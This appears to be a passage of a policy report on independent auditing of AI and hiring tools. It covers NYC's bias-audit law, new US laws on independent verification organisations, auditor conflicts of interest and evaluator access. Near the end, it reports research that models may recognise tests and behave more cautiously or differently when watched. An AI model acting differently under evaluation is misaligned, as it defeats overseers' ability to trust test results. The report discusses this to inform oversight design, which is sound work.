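Missing data make many of the ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose that *a* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them advanced, and *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all the unrecorded applicants belonged to this one, its true selection rate would lie between

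s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

In the example with 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants were instead divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%. The second assumption is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

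The rules also let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from many customers of the same software. Readers often can't tell how much of that data, if any, came from the employer named on the page. Where there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. One audit used randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats anyone. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They also don't specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

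### When the regulator looked, and when someone checked the regulator

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. It reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, then examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The possible violations concerned audit quality, data, publication and auditor independence. The Comptroller's staff also called the city's public hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, but 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

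Enforcement depends mostly on complaints. The department told the Comptroller that it had no evidence of widespread violations, but one would expect few complaints even if violations were widespread, because the hotline loses three calls in four and applicants cannot know whether a tool is covered.

The department's commissioner, Mayuga (2025), had told city councillors in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The city's technology office had expertise to offer, but the Comptroller found that the department seldom used it.

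Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Wright and colleagues write that the law does not give the department the power to look for violations on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the department may do so but rarely does.

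Local Law 144 requires outsiders to do the measuring, but it left several other decisions with whoever already made them or assigned them to no one. Employers decide whether the law applies to them, no one sets a pass mark, and the enforcing agency lacked the skill to read the reports. Because the law has so many faults, its poor record is weak evidence of how a better-designed audit requirement would perform. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether hiring discrimination has risen or fallen since the law took effect.

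### Newer American laws and proposals

In 2026, several states passed laws on outside evaluation. Some use independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the main laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it does | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit on catastrophic risk every year from 2028 | No designated body; auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers |
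| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Creates an official IVO status but requires no one to use an IVO | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 | Government Operations Agency keeps the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Sets up a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection |
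| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would have IVOs audit frontier models twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Would require the largest developers to undergo an IVO assessment every six months | Department of Commerce |

Illinois is the only state in the table that requires anyone to undergo an evaluation. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, says the audits cover the safety practices behind frontier models, the most capable general ones. The law largely avoids New York's problem with scope. There are few large frontier developers and most are well known, so outsiders should notice if one has no audit, whereas thousands of employers in New York might or might not be using a hiring tool covered by the law there.

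Connecticut's pilot differs from New York's law in two useful ways. The state sets the risk standards that an IVO measures against, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. Volunteering may therefore reduce a Connecticut company's legal risk, whereas a New York employer takes on legal risk by publishing audit results. But companies confident of passing will volunteer first, so a high pass rate in the pilot would be weak evidence about other systems on the market.

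California has started by setting standards for evaluators. To be designated as independent verification organizations (IVOs), they will have to show expertise, independence and documented methods, and the state is to have the designation in place by 2028. No one has to hire an IVO, so the law mainly helps buyers who want an outside check and cannot tell a serious evaluator from a poor one. A bill in Ohio would give evaluators more discretion by letting each IVO choose which risks to assess. It would create a voluntary licence, which the state could revoke if the IVO lost its independence or its methods became outdated. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

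The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would make it easier for IVOs to report unfavourable findings about a rich developer, but it would also shield an evaluator that carelessly approved a dangerous model.

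These laws specify who may evaluate more clearly than what result is good enough. Illinois requires an audit on catastrophic risk, but an auditor still needs to know how much risk is too much. If no public body sets that threshold, the auditor will probably use the developer's own safety framework, which would leave the developer in control of the criterion. The FRONTIER AI Act would have CAISI develop evaluation frameworks and standards, which could fill the gap. How the states or Congress might pay for IVOs is a separate problem with its own conflicts of interest.

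### Testing by government

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency for measurement. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who got past them, such as helping to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through a joint national security taskforce.

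The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does similar work. Its technical researchers test leading models, often before release. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it is not a regulator. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI and published their findings.

Government testers can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers to design tests that no company could write. Unlike private testers, they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. But they still need its cooperation, which gives the developer some leverage over what they test and how quickly.

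President Trump tried to make this cooperation more regular with an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A month may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to develop new ones or to retest a model after the developer fixes a fault.

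The order called for a framework for these reviews by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished it on time but would not say whether they would publish it. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. On 9 September ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies wrote to the president to urge that the framework be published.

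There is a good case for keeping some test results secret, because a report explaining how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone to make one. The case for keeping the framework secret is weaker, because an attacker would gain little from a list of the risks under review, the general purpose of the tests and the rules for resolving a disagreement. Without that information, outsiders may know that a model was reviewed, but they cannot tell which dangers the government tested for or whether it set a pass mark.

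The EU has more formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, and it may evaluate a model itself when the developer's information is not enough. The amending law also makes the Commission responsible for assessing, before sale, systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessor. The Commission thus requests and approves the standards, assesses some products against them and supervises the developers afterwards. As in Amsterdam's welfare project, one body makes many of the decisions, but the Commission does not sell the systems and a court can overrule it.

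### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. The companies are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response to them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not say who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and still keep its promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would gain customers if accreditation were required. The gap still matters, because the assessments are supposed to make the companies' word more credible.

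New York's experience suggests that defining auditor independence would help but would not be enough, because somebody also has to check whether auditors meet the definition. Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the Comptroller still found possible problems with independence. Illinois law has a similar requirement, so a large developer that signed the White House accord and must also comply with the Illinois law will face a stricter test in Illinois than under the accord.

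### Are auditors and officials ready?

Critics of required audits object to their cost and to the state of the methods. A €30,000 audit would add a fifth to the invented city's licence fee but would be trivial for a company that trains frontier models. Desai, whose firm would earn the fees, accepts that a process too expensive for smaller developers would leave part of the market unchecked. The laws in Illinois and Congress deal with this by covering only very large developers. Cost doesn't seem to explain much of the silence in New York, where the required calculation is simple division.

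The worry about methods is more serious, because a poor audit can lead an employer to overlook a problem it would otherwise have investigated. Gerchick and colleagues describe a dashboard that marked every result for a tool green, based on test data alone. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

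Kalkar and colleagues report that there are few qualified evaluators, and that they often share professional circles and ideas about risk with the staff of the companies they examine. If both groups worry about the same dangers, even an honest and competent audit can miss dangers that neither group thought to look for.

Waiting for the methods to mature is also a problem, because few people will train as auditors until somebody has to hire them. New York's law created a market, and 11 firms had published audits by late 2024, but the law lacked anyone competent to reject a bad audit. California's designation is due in 2028, the same year as Illinois's first audits. If Illinois's developers hire from California's list, each state's law could make up for part of what the other lacks, though neither law requires this.

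The same shortage is an argument against relying on the state. New York's department had to enforce a law in a field it did not know. The Commission used about a dozen officials to review all the draft AI standards in February 2025. Specialist institutes such as CAISI and its British counterpart are better placed, but they recruit from the same companies and universities as everyone else, so they may share the industry's blind spots.

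Governments can also have an interest in the result. A government that wants its own country's companies to beat foreign competitors, or that plans to use the models itself, has reasons to keep a test short and its findings quiet. This may have contributed to the cut from 90 days to 30, but the drafts alone don't show that, and officials could have chosen 30 days because new models now come out so quickly.

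One advantage of public bodies is that other public bodies can audit them. When New York City's department did its job badly, another public auditor had the right to examine its files and publish the findings, and the department had to respond. The employers' private auditors faced no comparable check. Much of this advantage is lost when a framework is secret, because outsiders can't show that officials broke rules only officials have seen.

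### Who does what

| Arrangement | Who decides whether it applies | Who sets the criterion | Who measures | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU self-certification (from December 2027) | The developer, which must register any exemption it claims | EU law in outline, private standards bodies in detail, the developer for the rest | The developer | The developer, and authorities on request | The developer; authorities can order a correction or withdrawal |
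| EU assessment by a notified body | EU law, partly depending on whether the developer follows the standards | EU law and the standards bodies | An approved outside assessor | The developer, the assessor and authorities | The assessor can refuse a certificate; authorities can order a withdrawal |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer, without telling anyone | The city sets the measure; nobody sets a pass mark | An auditor whom the employer hires | The public, if the employer posts a summary | The city can fine an employer for a missing audit, but not for a bad score |
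| Connecticut's pilot | The company, by volunteering | The state | One of up to five approved IVOs | The company, which can use a pass in court | The company; a court can take a pass into account |
| CAISI agreements and the June 2026 order | The developer, by agreeing | Government officials, under an unpublished framework | Government testers | Officials and the developer | The developer; officials need some other legal power to stop a release |
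| White House accord | The company, by signing | The company, for the most part | An outside assessor, with no set qualifications | The company and a committee of its board | The company |

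## Who chooses and pays the outside evaluator

Illinois's audits, New York's bias audits and the White House accord all use an outside evaluator, but the company being evaluated usually chooses and pays that evaluator. Even an evaluator that had no part in building the system probably wants the company to hire it again the next year.

Suppose an auditor charges the vendor of the city's fraud tool €30,000 a year and can expect to keep the work for five years if the vendor is satisfied. If a critical first report ends the relationship, the auditor loses the remaining €120,000. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even without a bribe or a threat. The vendor can also choose a lenient auditor to begin with, or pay too little for proper tests.

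An auditor risks losing more than the audit fee by upsetting a client that also buys other services from it. Enron, the American energy company whose collapse brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, as Brundage and colleagues note. A formal duty to someone else does not remove the pressure to please whoever pays. Some Boeing employees certified aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. In internal surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

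### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when the audited company loses this control comes from factories. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly outside audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed scientific degrees and new certification every two years, could not audit one plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.

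Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were due for this kind of audit. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
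2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

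The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges took surprise measurements at some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the ordinary audits with the real levels.

Ordinary auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just under the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. In the surprise measurements, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

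Under the new rules, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the fall was 19 points after the researchers adjusted for this.

Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. For the main measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

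Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Accurate audits changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to expect a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

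### Why the same auditors matter

Auditors volunteered for the reformed scheme, so it may have attracted the more honest ones. Duflo and colleagues could check this because some audit firms (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second) worked under the new rules at some plants while other plants hired them directly. These firms reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often under the new rules. If they were simply more honest than their competitors, they would have been honest at both groups of plants. Extra income or the knowledge of being studied cannot easily explain the difference either, because both would affect all of a firm's work.

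The terms of each job therefore seem to have changed what the firms reported. The evidence is weaker in a stricter test that compares each audit reading with the surprise measurement at the same plant. In that test, the same firms again reported higher pollution under the new rules, but the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the reformed plants got all four together. The sample was too small to test each separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would achieve much alone. An auditor who was paid more could still invent the readings. Rechecks would give little incentive to report accurately if the auditor still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford the laboratory work.

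Pay for accuracy may have helped. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But it began across the whole reformed group at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

The researchers estimate the cost of the whole reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures are far from definitive. They add that two years may be too short to see whether auditors would start to collude with the colleges that checked them.

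### What an audit of software could copy

The city could adapt much of this for its fraud tool. An auditor chosen by lot could examine 200 of the 1,000 flags, and a second team could re-examine 40 of those without warning. If the auditor had reported that 60% of flags were correct when the true figure was 30%, the second team would probably confirm only about 12 of the 24 flags in its sample that the auditor had marked correct.

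A judgement about whether a general AI model could help someone build a weapon is harder to recheck than an instrument reading. One expert's opinion can only be compared with another's, so a bonus for accuracy could end up rewarding agreement. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where getting started takes a lot of time.

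Many of the Gujarat auditors also appear to have known that their figures were false, which makes them easier to deter than people who deceive themselves. In the laboratory experiments on auditors, advisers who earned a flat fee still favoured their own side. Random assignment might not prevent this bias if an evaluator then spent months working beside a developer's staff. A recheck could still expose it, because it compares results regardless of anyone's motives.

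### Shopping for a rating

A company that can choose among several evaluators can get a favourable verdict even if they are all honest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell a package of loans paid a credit rating agency to grade its risk. If one agency would not give the top grade, the bank could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Investors relied on the grades and lost heavily when the housing market fell.

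*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models the market for credit ratings. An agency privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad, and the seller pays for a rating only if it wants to publish it. Some investors allow for this, while others take ratings at face value. An agency that inflates a rating earns a fee now but risks its future profits if the investment fails. In the model, competition between agencies can make the market work worse, because it gives sellers more ratings to choose from. Ratings inflation is also worse in boom times and when more investors take ratings at face value.

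Vendors can shop for a favorable evaluation even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose that half of all fraud tools are good, and that each evaluator passes 80% of good tools and 20% of bad ones. Suppose also that evaluators make errors independently and that vendors publish only passing results.

| Evaluators the vendor can try | Good tools with at least one pass | Bad tools with at least one pass | Share of tools with a pass that are good |
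|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 67% | 60% |

A city that sees one certificate and assumes the vendor tried one evaluator will be 80% confident in the tool. If the vendor tried five, the city should be only 60% confident, not much more than the 50% it would have with no certificate.

Competition can also tempt evaluators to lower their standards. Suppose an evaluator can earn €50,000 by passing a bad tool, has a 10% chance of being exposed, and would lose future profits worth €800,000 if exposed. The expected loss is €80,000, which is more than the evaluator would gain. If a rival takes half of those future profits, the expected loss falls to €40,000 and passing the bad tool becomes profitable.

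Studies of real ratings are consistent with this. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge up front. An agency that keeps its fee whatever the grade has less reason to inflate it, but a seller can still pay three agencies and publish only the best rating. To prevent that, somebody would have to record every evaluation when a company commissions it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop AI developers from shopping for auditors. The small number of specialist evaluators limits such shopping today, but laws that increase their number will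 also give developers more choice.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Evaluators of the most capable AI models have written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum began in December 2025 with eight members, including METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced models, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Transluce, another non-profit member, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. On 4 December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

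AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake the developer's competitors hold in it. The checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, no payment or reward should depend on their findings, and they should keep full editorial control. These terms would rule out an arrangement like Enron's. But the ban on payments and rewards that depend on findings is hard to enforce when a contract is up for renewal, because a company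 can decline to renew without saying that the findings were the reason.

Developers have started to hire outside evaluators on broadly similar principles, and Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced work with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Accenture's independence is less clear than METR's. Kalkar and colleagues write that Anthropic partnered with Accenture to create its evaluation practice, which is a significant tie even if Accenture owns no Anthropic shares. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners.

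### What the standard leaves out

Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, thinks the Forum's members are too close to the industry to provide credible oversight. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which fund evaluators. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The chief executive of one evaluator, Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at a philanthropic organisation that funds work on AI. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if investors in oil companies funded the charities that funded an environmental inspector.

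People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard, the only reply he reports. This led to a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which argues that the standard has several large gaps.

The employment question covers only the present, while the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR helped with a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI on GPT-4o and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of that model.

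Job talks are a related gap. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR disclosed more than it had to in answering that question. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts might also cover job talks, but he objects that the checklist has no specific question about them, so a less careful evaluator could complete it truthfully and leave them out.

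AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire under AEF-1. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

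Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The last of these gaps is that an evaluator may soften a report because it hopes to be invited to test the next model. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, wrote in January 2026 that assessors "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings that could make them lose access. Disclosure does little about this conflict, because every evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill has it.

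None of Bak-Coleman's examples shows that a tie changed a finding. He says his argument concerns the structure and whether the public can trust it, and Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest has the same focus. METR applies a similar test to itself, asking whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts. An evaluator is poorly placed to judge this about itself, so someone else should apply the test.

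Strict limits on past employment would shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, and many people who know how such models work learned it at the companies that build them. They propose a cooling-off period for moves in either direction between industry and auditing. American heart specialists use a milder rule when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with a relevant tie to a company may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could likewise let a former OpenAI employee explain OpenAI's systems while colleagues without that history reach the conclusions.

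### Other sources of money

Changing who pays removes some conflicts and introduces others.

| Who pays | Who would normally choose the evaluator | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | A favourable report may bring more work |
| Customers | The customers | A customer that has already bought the system may want to hear that it works |
| Insurers | The insurer | Harms that the policy does not cover cost the insurer nothing |
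| The state | Officials | Officials may want domestic companies to succeed, or may use the system themselves |
| Philanthropists | The donor funds an evaluator, but the developer often controls access | Donors may own shares in AI companies or care about only some risks |
| Developers, through a voluntary pool | An industry body or a separate trust | The companies can stop paying |
| Developers, through a compulsory levy | A fund administrator | Evaluators depend on the administrator, and gain if the law requires more evaluations |

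Customers want accurate information before they buy, but each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. A hospital that commissions a thorough test of a sepsis model bears the full cost, while neighbouring hospitals can use the result for free. Insurers have a stronger interest in measuring risk accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate it. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, though two of them work for an AI insurance company. There is so little evidence that they do not recommend any one payment model.

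Philanthropy has paid for much of the outside evaluation so far. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this funding unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pool money in a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would get the fund started. Pooling weakens the link between one company's fee and one evaluator's report, but the contributors would still share an interest in lenient evaluations. Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves developers considerable discretion.

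Meta has tried a stronger version of voluntary funding for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over posts that Meta removes or leaves up. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and the members' contracts are with the trust rather than with Meta. This protects the board from retaliation by Meta executives in the short term, but the board will still need Meta to add money to the trust eventually.

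### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues want legislation to make the payments compulsory. Companies would pay evaluation fees in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much work their systems require. A fund administrator would collect the fees and choose the IVOs that carry out the evaluations. Neither companies nor IVOs would help govern the fund.

An IVO would bid by submitting a testing plan. A committee would first check the bidders' methods, expertise and security, then compare costs only among those that qualified. If several qualified, the committee could rotate assignments or hold a competition. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose the evaluator most likely to approve its product.

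The administrator would pay the evaluator as it completed each agreed part of the work. The administrator would not need to see the findings before paying, and would pay no more for a favourable verdict or a longer list of faults. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

This plan shares Gujarat's main features. The company no longer controls who chooses and pays the evaluator, and somebody can repeat the measurements. The plan does not pay evaluators directly for accuracy, although quality reviews would influence who gets future work. The Gujarat experiment supports the plan only partly, because the researchers raised the money for the auditors' pool themselves and did not test whether a government could collect it from unwilling companies.

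Kalkar and colleagues look to other industries for evidence that the proposed fund could work. American public companies pay a compulsory fee to fund the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that support the government's review of new medicines. Both show that a legislature can make an industry pay for scrutiny, but neither quite matches the fund, because public companies still hire their own auditors and government staff review the medicines. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

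The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a bank or other financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. A regulator could do the same with an AI developer before a national fund exists. The threat of such a review might also make developers more careful about which evaluators they hire voluntarily.

The proposed fund would create new conflicts of interest. Evaluators would have reason to please the administrator and to support laws that require more evaluations. Companies would lobby over the fees, and a hostile government could underfund the system by keeping them low. Kalkar and colleagues propose public approval of the budget, a yearly published audit and fixed terms for the committee to address some of these problems. These conflicts still seem easier to manage than the present one, because no single company could end an evaluator's income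 after a bad report.

### Friends, former colleagues and shared worries

Changing who pays evaluators would not change their friendships or beliefs. Several of the Forum's members have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a great deal of money into preventing AI catastrophes. Some staff of AI companies have belonged to the same social circles. An evaluator may find it harder to accuse a friend of carelessness than a stranger, even if neither can affect the evaluator's pay. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about ties with family, friends and colleagues.

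Shared beliefs can bias an evaluation in more than one direction. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a forum post, quotes METR's mission of assessing catastrophic risks from AI systems that act autonomously. It also quotes Apollo Research's hope that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour might persuade people to propose safety regulation or a general slowdown. An evaluator with that hope has a reason to find alarming behaviour, whereas being paid by the developer would give it a reason not to. These pressures need not cancel out, because the same evaluator could exaggerate a remote danger and fail to test how the model treats job applicants.

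Kalkar and colleagues call the wider problem "ideological capture". They want the committee that assigns the work to consider evaluators' experience with affected groups. But a fund that chose from the same few hundred specialists would still hire evaluators with many of the same assumptions.

In its letter, the Forum asks companies to bring in several evaluators with different viewpoints and to let them explain where they disagree. This could expose something that one group takes for granted. It would work better if someone other than the developer chose the evaluators, because a company that picks them all can avoid those most likely to disagree with it.

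## What the outside evaluator may see and publish

Suppose the city removes financial pressure on the fraud tool's auditor by having a public fund pick her by lot and pay her in advance. She is honest and good at her job, but the welfare agency, which wants to keep the tool, still decides which files she can open. It gives her the 1,000 flagged claims, and she correctly reports that 30% of the flags were right. To find out how many wrong claims the tool missed, she would also have to check a sample of the 9,000 claims it did not flag. The agency refuses to share them, citing privacy. Those files contain 300 of the city's 600 wrong claims, so her readers never learn that the tool misses half of them.

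Developers of general AI models can steer an evaluator in the same way, intentionally or not. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders who see non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts. The public rarely sees the terms of these contracts.

### What each kind of access can show

The most common arrangement is "black-box" access, in which the evaluator sends a model requests and reads its answers. One working example proves that a model can do something dangerous, but proving that it can't is much harder. A model that refuses 300 dangerous requests in a row could still comply about 1% of the time, because a model with that compliance rate would refuse 300 random requests in a row about once in 20 attempts.

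That calculation assumes that the model treats a test like real use. Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, warns that a deceptive model able to recognise a test could look harmless in it and behave differently later. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, the rate at which it wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Transluce found that models gave slightly more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee. Newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, Transluce's leader told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

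With "white-box" access, an evaluator can examine the numbers inside a model and retrain it, for example to check whether it has a hidden ability. "Grey-box" access gives some of this, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. Neither shows whether the company has a more dangerous model in-house or follows its own safety rules. To check those, the evaluator needs to see the company's documents and working systems and talk to its staff.

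| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The model gave dangerous help in 4 of our 300 tests | The model will never give dangerous help |
| Model internals | We found no sign that the model was holding back in our tests | The company has no more capable model |
| Documents | The records show that the company followed its release rules | Staff did what the records describe |
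| Staff and working systems | The safeguard we examined works in daily use | Nobody concealed anything from us |

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers staff the most important source of information. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. But staff may censor themselves, or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the evaluator can't see. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to combine all the sources and check them against one another.

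Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them, and the score would mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that readers cannot fully trust an evaluation unless the evaluator has privacy from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that hides each side's material from the other, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

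### Designing a test and running it

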